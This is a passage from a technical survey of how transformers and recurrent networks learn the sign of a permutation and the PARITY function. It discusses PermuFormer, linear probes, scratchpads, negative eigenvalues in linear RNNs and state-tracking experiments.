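The sign also got into one of the data sets by accident. A Schubert polynomial is a polynomial attached to a permutation. The product of the polynomials of α and β is a sum of Schubert polynomials, and the structure constant is the number of times the polynomial of γ occurs in that sum. The constant can be non-zero only if γ has as many inversions as α and β together, in which case the three permutations have an even number of inversions in total.

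Most triples have a constant of zero, so Chau and colleagues had to choose which zeros to include. They originally created zeros by taking a triple with a non-zero constant and swapping two entries in one of its permutations. The swap made the total number of inversions odd. For permutations of four and five numbers, the total's parity therefore gave away whether the constant was zero. (The paper states this rule with odd and even the wrong way round.)

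Language models found the shortcut when Chau and colleagues asked them to write a program for the task. GPT-4o's best program for permutations of four numbers was right on every test example, but the model was right 57% of the time when it answered directly. Chau and colleagues have since corrected the data. The small transformers scored about 95% on these tasks, but that is little evidence that they learned the sign, because logistic regression, which only adds up a separate contribution from each input and can't compute a sign, scored about 90%.

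### One model for six encodings

*PermuFormer*, by Henry Kvinge, describes a decoder with 75 million parameters, 12 layers and a vocabulary of 186 tokens. It receives permutations of 2 to 11 numbers in one-line notation, cycle notation, inversion vectors, Lehmer codes, reduced words or RSK pairs. Each training example is an equation with the question on the left and the answer on the right, and the model learns to write only the answer.

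There are 306 tasks in three families. The first has 30 tasks, which translate one encoding to another. The second has 192 tasks, which ask for one of 32 properties of a permutation, such as its sign or its number of fixed points, in any of the six encodings. The third has 84 tasks, which cover 14 operations and comparisons, such as composing two permutations, in the same six encodings.

Kvinge generated 39.8 million training examples, drawing equally from the three families and the ten sizes. Training used 1.65 million batches of 32, a little more than one pass through the data. None of the 200,001 evaluation examples appeared in the training data.

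Two tasks concern the sign directly. In one, the model outputs +1 or −1, and in the other it decides whether the permutation is even. Together they have about 834,000 training examples, or roughly 14,000 for each combination of encoding and size. There are almost 40 million permutations of eleven numbers, so at that size the model can't succeed by memorising them.

Early versions of the model struggled with the sign and some other single-token answers. They did better at producing RSK pairs, which seem harder to calculate but take many tokens to write. Kvinge therefore added a witness to many of the single-token tasks, so that the model writes an intermediate result before its answer.

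| Task | Witness |
|---|---|
| Sign, or whether the permutation is even | length (the number of inversions) |
| Length | reduced word |
| Number of inversions | inversion vector |
| Number of cycles | list of cycle lengths |
| Length of the longest increasing subsequence | shape of the RSK pair |

According to *PermuFormer*, learning improved substantially on these tasks once they had witnesses, though the sign remained one of the harder tasks. The comparison is between versions of one model, so other changes between them may have contributed.

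For the sign, the witness is a single number, the permutation's length. The model has to output the exact length first, without writing out a reduced word. The length is also very sensitive, because every swap of two entries changes it. But a model can learn the length gradually, entry by entry, which it can't do with the sign. This is probably part of why the witness helps.

Kvinge counts an answer as correct only if every token matches, including the witness, so a correct sign after a wrong length counts as an error.

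### Length before sign

Kvinge also used linear probing to look for the point at which the answer can be predicted from the model's activations. A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a property, such as the sign, from a network's activations. *PermuFormer* reports a separate probe for each layer at each of five stages, from the equals sign that ends the question to the token just before the answer. Each probe was trained on about 1,700 examples and tested on about 430.

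The probes could predict a permutation's length from the activations at the equals sign, before the model had written anything. They could predict its sign only once the model was writing the witness. Kvinge finds this gap notable because the sign follows from the length by a simple rule. Kvinge suggests that one reason may be the sign's high sensitivity. The sign may also be present earlier in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

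The two probes are scored differently, which could account for much of the gap. The score for length is R², the share of the variance that the probe explains, which gives partial credit for answers that are nearly right. Every question also starts with the size of the permutation. If the probe's examples are spread evenly over the ten sizes, as in the evaluation data, size alone explains 85% of the variance in length, because larger permutations tend to have more inversions.

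Even an R² of 99% would leave a typical error of about one inversion. If the errors are normally distributed, rounding the probe's estimate to the nearest whole number gives the right parity only about 51% of the time. A probe can therefore predict the length accurately but be almost useless for predicting the sign.

Once the model has output the length, the sign is easy to find. A permutation of up to eleven numbers has between 0 and 55 inversions, so the model only has to classify 56 number tokens as even or odd. Chiang and Cholak's construction for PARITY ends with a similar step, in which the network looks up whether a position is odd or even.

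The results for sign are averages over all six encodings, so probes might be able to predict the sign early for one encoding without the averages showing it. Cycle notation is a candidate, because the sign follows from the size of the permutation and the number of cycles. Probes could predict the number of cycles from the activations at the equals sign when the question used cycle notation, but only much later for the other encodings. Similarly, they could predict the length of the longest increasing subsequence early for RSK pairs, where it is the length of the first row.

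Kvinge also mapped the model's activations in two dimensions as it computed inverses. Permutations of similar length tended to lie near each other, and so did permutations that shared any other property Kvinge checked, except sign and order (how many times one must apply the permutation to get back to the start). The maps are a rough tool, but they are consistent with the probe results.

### Accuracy by encoding

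RSK pairs were the hardest encoding for PermuFormer in all three families of tasks, especially for operations such as composition. This fits the prediction that the sign should be hard to find from an RSK pair. It isn't evidence for sensitivity in particular, though, because almost any calculation on an RSK pair is awkward, and RSK pairs and reduced words also take more tokens than the other encodings.

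For single properties, the best encoding is usually the one from which the answer can be read directly. *PermuFormer* lists length among the harder tasks except from reduced words, and the longest increasing subsequence except from RSK pairs. It also lists the sign, without naming an exception. We expect reduced words to be an exception there too, since a model that can get the length from them needs only its parity to get the sign.

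The model learned translations between encodings fastest and ended up most accurate on them. It had little trouble even with the sequential steps of the RSK algorithm. Kvinge conjectures that a long answer itself works as a scratchpad. The networks of Chau and colleagues failed at converting RSK pairs, but they were much smaller and had to give the whole answer at once.

PermuFormer doesn't seem to convert every encoding into one common internal form. Kvinge compared its activations for the same 100 permutations in different encodings, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The scores between one-line notation and the other encodings were close to 1 when the task was to compare two permutations, but below 0.5 when the task was to multiply by a swap of neighbours.

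Other work trains a separate network for each encoding, which makes the encodings easier to compare. In *Permutations as a testbed for studying the effect of input representations on learning*, a 2025 workshop paper by Scullen and others, the best encoding depended on the architecture and the number of training examples. With enough examples, the networks learned most tasks from any encoding, which suggests that the encoding often determines how much data a network needs rather than whether it can learn the task. The sign of a permutation could still be an exception.

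A network may also solve the same task in different ways depending on the encoding. *Probing the effect of data representation on transformer learning* (Scullen, Kvinge and Jenne, 2026) compares small transformers trained on several encodings of the same permutations. It uses linear probes and similarity scores, and switches off attention heads to see which ones matter. Networks that computed the length of the longest increasing subsequence converged on similar internal computations whatever the encoding. For other statistics the results varied more, and some networks used an algorithm specific to their encoding.

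### Fine-tuning on new tasks

Pretraining on many encodings could make a model less dependent on the encoding of a new task. To test this, Kvinge continued training (fine-tuned) PermuFormer on tasks it had not seen, once for each encoding. The comparison models included the same architecture trained from scratch and an MLP with three hidden layers. The table gives accuracies from three runs each, with 95% confidence intervals.

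| Task and encoding | PermuFormer, pretrained | Same architecture from scratch | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruhat order, RSK pair | 99.4% ± 0.4 | 85.8% ± 2.8 | 87.3% ± 0.9 |
| mHeight, one-line notation | 95.4% ± 1.1 | 98.9% ± 1.3 | 66.5% ± 3.5 |
| mHeight, cycle notation | 85.2% ± 4.1 | 55.2% ± 3.1 | 49.8% ± 2.1 |
| Schubert structure constants, one-line notation | 92.3% ± 4.9 | 65.4% ± 3.8 | 86.4% ± 28.0 |
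| Schubert structure constants, Lehmer code | 79.7% ± 34.6 | 62.9% ± 1.3 | 90.9% ± 2.3 |
| Degree of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, one-line notation | 65.1% ± 5.3 | 56.8% ± 8.9 | 66.7% ± 1.2 |

The Bruhat order arranges permutations by their reduced words, and comparing permutations in this order was already a pretraining task. Each Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial is defined for a pair of permutations, and no simple formula for its degree is known.

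The pretrained model usually did best, and it lost less accuracy than the others when the encoding was inconvenient. On mHeight, the model trained from scratch was slightly better than the pretrained model in one-line notation but 30 points worse in cycle notation.

Some of the intervals in *PermuFormer* are too wide to show which model is better. For Schubert constants in Lehmer code, the pretrained model's interval runs from 45% to above 100%, and the MLP's interval in one-line notation is nearly as wide. On the degree task in one-line notation, Pythia-70m, a general language model of similar size that Kvinge also fine-tuned, scored highest at 73.4% ± 5.3, but its interval overlaps with PermuFormer's.

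None of these tasks involves predicting the sign directly, but the Schubert task is related to it, because a triple with an odd total length always has a constant of zero. PermuFormer had already been trained to compute lengths, which may explain part of its large lead over the model trained from scratch. The MLPs also did better than that model on the Schubert task in all six encodings, though only slightly in some. They did worse on mHeight in every encoding, so neither architecture was better on both tasks.

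### General language models

Kvinge gave 150 of the evaluation questions, 50 for each of three sizes, to three general language models. The models received a guide to the notation but had no tools, such as a calculator or the ability to run code.

| Size of permutation | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | PermuFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 32% | 74% | 100% |
| 8 | 52% | 30% | 62% | 100% |
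| 11 | 42% | 20% | 54% | 92% |

All three companies have since released newer models, so these scores don't show what the best current models can do. The scores also combine all kinds of tasks, with no separate result for the sign.

The comparison favours PermuFormer, as the paper acknowledges, because PermuFormer was trained on this notation and the other models had to learn it from the guide. The guide, which Claude 4.6 Sonnet wrote, also mistakenly defines the inversion vector by the rule for the Lehmer code. For 31254 that rule gives (2, 0, 0, 1, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). Roughly one evaluation question in five uses an inversion vector, and a model that followed the guide would get some of these wrong.

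On the other hand, the language models could reason at length before answering, and Gemini sometimes used more than 10,000 tokens on one question. PermuFormer could write only its witness and its answer.

### Words of swaps

A list of swaps can also encode a permutation. Petschack, Garbali and de Gier (2025), in *Learning the symmetric group*, trained transformers to read such a list and write the resulting permutation in one-line notation. They wanted to know whether a model trained on small permutations could handle larger ones.

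In the first experiment, words could swap any two of 25 numbers, but each training word moved at most ten of them. Petschack and colleagues chose those ten at random for each word, so all 25 numbers appeared in the training data. The model was almost always right on test words that could move all 25.

The second experiment allowed only swaps of neighbours. It used 16 numbers, and each training word again involved at most ten of them. Training on a single block of neighbouring places did not work well. Petschack and colleagues suspect that the model learned to find the block and treated every word as a small permutation. When they mixed several blocks of different sizes, which could overlap, accuracy was again close to 100%.

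These words have a fixed number of places, 24 in the first experiment and 120 in the second, and some places hold a swap that does nothing. The sign is the parity of the number of real swaps, so it depends on every place in the word.

The model never had to compute this parity. To find where a number ends up, it has to follow that number only through the swaps that move it, about four of the 24 in a typical training word. It wrote its answer one entry at a time, and although the finished list determines the sign, the result doesn't show that a transformer could give the sign directly. Petschack and colleagues leave open whether their models learned a general algorithm.

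### One token for each permutation

An encoding can also completely hide a permutation's structure. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) gave each of the 120 permutations of five numbers its own token. The model receives two tokens and predicts the token of the combined permutation. It was trained on 80% of the 14,400 possible pairs.

With this encoding, the permutations 31254 and 13254 are two different symbols, and nothing in the input shows that they differ by a single swap. The sensitivity of the sign to swaps therefore plays no direct role. A model could store the sign of each permutation separately, but it would then have no way to find the sign of a permutation that wasn't in its training data. The same paper found that models couldn't even predict that combining an unseen element with the identity gives the same element back.

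Kvinge and colleagues never gave the models labels for the sign. They trained linear probes to detect whether both input permutations were even, and compared the results with probes for a random set of 60 permutations. In some transformers the probes for even permutations did much better, so these networks had learned the distinction. In others the probes did little better than guessing, even though the network predicted the combined permutation accurately.

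The difference seemed to depend on training time. Even permutations were undetectable in models that converged after 20 to 50 epochs and detectable in those that took more than 100. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that slower training may lead to cleaner solutions that capture more of the algebra. The evidence comes from a few runs that varied a lot, but it shows that a network can combine permutations correctly without representing their signs in a form that a linear probe can detect.

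### Encodings as outputs

The encoding also matters when a model has to produce permutations. Severo and colleagues study models that choose several entries at once, independently of each other. In one-line notation, such a model can write lists that aren't permutations. Suppose it should produce 12 and 21 equally often. If each place is 1 or 2 with probability one half, the model writes 11 or 22 half of the time. A model that chooses all entries in a single pass can avoid invalid lists only by producing the same permutation every time.

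Lehmer codes avoid this problem. For two items, the first entry is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the second is always 0, so the only possible results are 12 and 21. Severo and colleagues also use two related encodings. Fisher–Yates draws record a shuffle in which each position in turn swaps its entry with one at the same or a later position. Insertion vectors record where each new item goes in a growing list.

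With all three encodings, models can learn varied distributions even in a single pass. One example is Mallows' model, a standard model of rankings in which each additional inversion makes a permutation less likely by a constant factor. Since the entries of a Lehmer code add up to the number of inversions, the probability of a permutation is a product of one factor per entry, and the entries can be chosen independently.

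The sign is harder to control than the number of inversions. The even permutations of three numbers are 123, 231 and 312, with the codes (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0). A model that chooses the entries independently and produces all three will also sometimes produce (0, 1, 0), which is the odd permutation 132. In general, if a model chooses the entries independently and produces only even permutations, each entry must be either always odd or always even. To produce all the even permutations and no odd ones, the model needs a second pass, in which it can take the earlier entries into account.

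Fisher–Yates draws can make one such constraint easy to learn. One task in Severo and colleagues' experiments was to learn cyclic permutations, in which all n numbers form a single cycle. These all have the same sign because each has one cycle. If every place except the last swaps with a strictly later one, the shuffle produces every cyclic permutation equally often and no other permutations. A model can therefore learn this distribution with independent choices, by never choosing the swap that leaves an entry where it is.

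Severo and colleagues also tested their models on reassembling jigsaw puzzles and on ranking films by a user's preferences. In the single-pass setting, traditional models could not even generate valid permutations on the new benchmarks, while models with the alternative encodings learned useful distributions. These experiments measure how well a model generates permutations, so they don't show whether it can determine a permutation's sign from its Lehmer code.

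## Writing out intermediate steps, and networks that keep a running state

A transformer can avoid much of the difficulty of PARITY by writing down the parity so far after every bit. Researchers call such written intermediate results a scratchpad or a chain of thought. For the string 01101, with 1 for odd and 0 for even, the running parities are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. Each follows from the one before it and the next bit:

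tᵢ = xᵢ XOR tᵢ₋₁, with t₀ = 0

XOR gives 0 if its two inputs are equal and 1 if they differ.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous parity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Next bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New parity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last new parity is the answer for the whole string. A model that gives this answer directly has to compute a function of sensitivity 5. With the scratchpad, it computes five functions, each of sensitivity 2. A flipped bit still changes every later parity, because each step uses the previous result, but no step depends on more than two tokens, however long the string is.

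Hahn and Rofin prove in their Theorem 7 that if a transformer writes down the state of any finite automaton after each symbol, the sensitivity of each step stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the length of the input. A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols one by one and moves between a fixed number of states. This bound holds because the new state depends only on the old state and the next symbol, which take up a fixed number of bits. PARITY needs one bit for each. An automaton with eight states and eight symbols needs three bits for each, so every step depends on six bits.

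Their lower limit on sharpness therefore disappears for long strings. This makes flat minima possible, but it doesn't prove that training finds them. Sensitivity also doesn't measure the difficulty of finding the right bit to read, which is different at each step.

Hahn and Rofin tested the prediction by training a small transformer in which one part reads the string and another writes the running parities. Sharpness stayed low even at about 300 bits and showed no clear increase with length. In their networks without a scratchpad, sharpness had reached 1 at about 30 bits. The networks differ in design and width, so the sharpness values aren't strictly comparable, but the trends are clearly different.

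Lintilhac and Shaikh reach a similar conclusion from their upper bound on the error, which grows with the number of bits in a subset parity. With a scratchpad, every step is a parity of two tokens, and they find that the bound for the whole chain grows only linearly with length. Without a scratchpad, the bound grows exponentially, though the actual error may grow more slowly.

### Labels for the intermediate steps

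A scratchpad can also help a network learn which bits matter. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied the parity of the bits at k unknown positions in a string of n bits. They split the task into a tree of pairwise products. Suppose the relevant bits are x₁, x₃, x₆ and x₈, written as +1 and −1. The model first writes x₁x₃ and x₆x₈, and then the product of these two results. For k relevant bits, it writes k − 1 tokens.

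Their transformer has one layer and one attention head. The attention scores depend only on position, and the feed-forward part is a fixed function φ with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. The average of two ±1 bits is 0 if they differ and +1 or −1 if they agree, so φ turns the average into their product. The network only has to learn which two earlier positions each new token should attend to.

During training, the loss compares every intermediate token with its correct value, and the model receives the correct earlier tokens instead of its own, a method called teacher forcing. Kim and Suzuki prove that under these conditions, with somewhat more than n² training strings, a single gradient step is enough to learn the task with high probability.

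At the start of training, attention is spread evenly, so the gradient for a new token contains a sum for each pair of earlier positions. Each sum is the total, over the training strings, of the product of the new token's correct value and the two bits at those positions. For the right pair, this product is always +1, so the sum over 10,000 strings is 10,000. For a typical wrong pair, +1 and −1 are equally common, so the sum is around 100 in magnitude. The gradient step therefore raises the attention scores of the two right positions far more than the others.

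If the loss covers only the final answer, the right pairs no longer stand out. For k proportional to n, Kim and Suzuki prove that any method using slightly inaccurate gradients then fails unless it takes more steps than any fixed power of n, even with exponentially many training strings. The proof assumes the worst possible gradient errors. Their guarantee for smaller training sets is much weaker. The comparison with the one-step result requires more than n¹¹ strings, which for n = 64 is more than the number of possible strings.

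The experiments show the difference at 64 bits. Kim and Suzuki trained four versions of the model on 100,000 strings, and these are the results for 32 relevant bits.

| What the loss covers | Earlier tokens during training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | the model's own | no better than guessing |
| All intermediate tokens | the model's own | intermediate error falls, but the final answer stays a guess |
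| All intermediate tokens | correct ones | learns the parity |
| All intermediate tokens | the model's own, with a consistency check | learns the parity, one level of the tree after another |

The second version fails because mistakes in early tokens spoil the later ones. The consistency check prevents this by passing unlabelled random strings through the network. As long as a level of the tree gives nearly the same output for every string, it has learned nothing useful, and the network blanks out the levels above it.

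The model trained only on the final answer lacked the intermediate labels, but it had no fewer steps of computation, because it also applied its layer to its own output 31 times. Each intermediate label depends on one of at most about 4,400 pairs of tokens, whereas the final label depends on one of about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets. The result therefore supports the argument of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues about uninformative gradients more than an explanation based on sensitivity.

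For full PARITY, the relevant positions are known, but training can still be hard even with intermediate labels. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that learns to compute the running parity with teacher forcing. The gradients vanished when the loss covered only these steps. Adding a second loss for "even pairs", an easier task whose answer depends only on the first and last bits, fixed this. Training on even pairs first moves the weights in a useful direction.

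Some models that learn a task with written steps can later solve it without them. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a simplified one-layer transformer first learns a hidden parity with a full scratchpad. Training then gradually removes the written steps, starting from the left, until the model gives the parity in a single step. The feed-forward part of this model uses a function that is 0 on even whole numbers and 1 on odd ones, so the network only has to find the relevant bits and add them.

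*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) instead replaces the written values with blank tokens, one stage at a time, so that the network has to hold them in its activations. For 16 relevant bits, training took 2,000 steps in four stages. Both methods save tokens after training, but someone still has to supply the intermediate values during training.

### The same update at every position

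A recurrent network can compute parity without writing out intermediate steps, because its state can hold the running parity. The update is the same XOR, in which a 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 flips it. On 01101, the state starts at 0 and becomes 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, the same values as in the scratchpad. Each update has a sensitivity of 2. The rule is the same at every position, so a network that has learned it can apply it to longer strings, provided that small errors don't build up until the two states become indistinguishable. A transformer without a scratchpad has a fixed number of layers, so it can't carry out n such updates one after another.

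The disadvantage is that the updates have to run in order, which makes training on long sequences slow. Linear recurrent networks, such as Mamba and DeltaNet, avoid this by restricting the update to

hᵢ = a(xᵢ) · hᵢ₋₁ + b(xᵢ)

Here a and b can be any learned functions of the current token, but the update can only multiply the state by a and add b. Computers can combine many such updates in parallel. PARITY fits this form if a 0 leaves the state unchanged (a = 1, b = 0) and a 1 turns h into 1 − h (a = −1, b = 1).

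But most of these models kept the value of a between 0 and 1 so that the state couldn't grow without limit. On a string of ones, a = ½ and b = 1 give the states 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. After enough steps, the computer rounds consecutive states to the same number, and the network can't tell an odd count from an even one. With a = 1, the state counts the ones, but it grows without limit, and the output layer still has to determine whether the count is odd.

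Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved that this problem is general. When the state is a vector, a is a matrix, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches, shrinks or flips certain directions. A linear recurrent network with finite precision and a fixed number of layers can compute PARITY for inputs of every length only if at least one of its matrices has an eigenvalue that is negative or not a real number. Earlier work had proved this for diagonal matrices, the kind Mamba uses.

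The remedy in Mamba is to replace each factor s, which lies between 0 and 1, with 2s − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. DeltaNet needs a similar rescaling. Neither change makes the model slower. Grazzi and colleagues trained the models on sequences of 3 to 40 tokens and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. In the table, a score of 0 matches random guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy, and each score is the best of three runs.

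| Model | Eigenvalues from 0 to 1 | Eigenvalues from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| DeltaNet | 0.017 | 1.000 |

On a test of length generalisation, a transformer scored 0.022 and sLSTM, a nonlinear recurrent network, scored 1.000. The transformer's score therefore doesn't show how well it did on short strings.

Negative eigenvalues matter for permutations too. The matrix that swaps the first two entries of a list turns (1, −1, 0) into (−1, 1, 0), so it has an eigenvalue of −1. Its other eigenvalues are 1, so its determinant, the product of all its eigenvalues, is −1, as it is for any swap. A matrix whose eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1 can't have this determinant. With negative eigenvalues allowed, a single DeltaNet layer fully learned to track five items through a sequence of swaps. When the sequence could contain any of the 120 permutations of the five items, no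 model got a whole sequence of 30 right.

A permutation that moves k items can need up to k − 1 swaps, but one DeltaNet layer performs only one swap per token. *DeltaProduct* (2025) therefore lets a layer apply several swap-like matrices for each token.

The advantage also appears when the models learn from text. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned permutations into short Python sessions that shuffle the values of five variables and occasionally print one of them. The models learned only by predicting the next token. In all five runs, DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned to track the variables, even in sessions longer than those it was trained on. A transformer of the same size did not learn the task.

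Siems and colleagues also found one attention-like head in DeltaNet that consistently used an eigenvalue of −1. Restricting this head to eigenvalues between 0 and 1 ruined the predictions, while restricting any other head had no effect. The researchers expect difficulties with real programs, where the input often doesn't show which change occurred, for instance when a swap depends on a random number. The model must then track probabilities, and for some sequences the state of a linear network shrinks exponentially.

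### The sign as a shortcut

Transformers sometimes use the sign of a permutation to solve the harder problem of tracking how items have been rearranged. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five items. After each permutation, the model had to predict the current arrangement of the items. The models learned one of two methods, and changing only the order of the training data could change which one a model learned.

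In the associative algorithm, the network combines neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. This works because regrouping the permutations without reordering them doesn't change the final result. Each layer can double the number of permutations combined into each result, so 100 permutations take about seven layers.

In the parity-associative algorithm, the network computes the sign of the whole product in its early layers, then works out the rest of the answer with the same kind of pairing. The sign is −1 if the sequence contains an odd number of odd permutations, so the network only has to count them to find the sign.

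Li and colleagues used activation patching to tell the two methods apart. They changed the first permutation in a sequence and ran the model on the result. They then copied in the activations from the original run for the first few positions at one layer, and checked whether the original answer came back. In both kinds of model, the number of positions they had to restore grew roughly exponentially with depth, as pairing predicts. In some models, though, restoring activations in a range of middle layers recovered everything about the answer except its sign, so the sign must have reached the last position earlier, by a separate route.

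Results from linear probes were consistent with this. In the models that seemed to use the sign, probes could predict it from early layers, well before they could predict the arrangement. In the others, probes could predict the sign only at the last layer or not at all. The models that used the sign also had attention heads that attended almost only to odd permutations. Together, the tests are good evidence that the models use two different methods, although Li and colleagues note that the actual computation is probably messier than either algorithm.

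The models that used the sign learned it first, for sequences of all lengths up to 100, and learned the arrangement only later. They usually ended up with a higher loss than the purely associative models, and their predictions of the arrangement failed at shorter lengths. Li and colleagues could also get a model to use this method by first training it on the sign alone.

The sign is hard to learn from one-line notation, but it is the easy part here because each permutation is a single token. In one-line notation, 31254 is five tokens, and the model must compare them with each other to find the sign. In the sequences of Li and colleagues, 31254 is one token that is always odd. There are at most 120 such tokens, so a model can memorise their signs.

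The permutations 31254, 13254 and 12354 are odd, even and odd, so their product is even in any order. The resulting arrangement does depend on the order, so the sign is easier to compute. Knowing the sign also halves the number of possible arrangements, from 120 to 60 for five items.

The remaining problem is PARITY on 100 values, which the encoders of Kövér and colleagues failed to learn from one label per string. Li and colleagues gave the model a label after every permutation, so each training sequence also contained 99 shorter problems. This probably made the task easier, much as the curriculum of Abbe and colleagues did. Li and colleagues also used decoders instead of encoders, and their models were much larger. No experiment separates the effects of these three differences.

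### What the written steps cost

A scratchpad for PARITY needs one extra token per bit, and the model has to run once for each token. Errors also accumulate. If each step on a 100-bit string is wrong 1% of the time, the final parity is right only about 57% of the time, even counting the cases where two errors cancel.

Fewer, larger steps save tokens but make each step harder. Writing the parity after every tenth bit takes a tenth of the tokens, but each step has a sensitivity of 11 instead of 2. Computing the sign of a permutation involves the same choice. Starting from one-line notation, a model could compare one pair of entries at a time and update a running sign, which takes 55 steps for eleven entries. PermuFormer writes only the total number of inversions before the sign, so it has to do all the counting in a single step.

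He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested how short a scratchpad can be. They used sequences of even permutations of five items, whose sign gives no information because it is always the same. Small transformers that wrote the running product after every permutation were always right on sequences of up to 128. With filler in place of the written steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models that wrote only some of the running products also did no better than guessing. This failure may come from training, because a four-layer network without a scratchpad could track about 30 permutations when it had a label at every position.

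For this task, He and colleagues argue that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no scratchpad can't do better than guessing on long sequences, however it is trained. The argument doesn't apply to PARITY, which a two-layer transformer can express at every length. A scratchpad only makes PARITY easier to learn.

General language models need far more tokens per step. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same task in words, as a series of rotations of an object, and allowed it up to 2,048 reasoning tokens. It answered correctly 62% of the time for four rotations and 7.5% of the time for twelve.

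The other drawback is that someone has to know the intermediate steps. For PARITY and for the sign, the rule is known, so a short program can write correct scratchpads for any number of training examples. For a hidden parity, the labels used by Kim and Suzuki depend on which bits matter, so anyone who can supply them already knows the subset the network is supposed to find. If nobody knows how to compute a label step by step, nobody can write correct scratchpads to train on.
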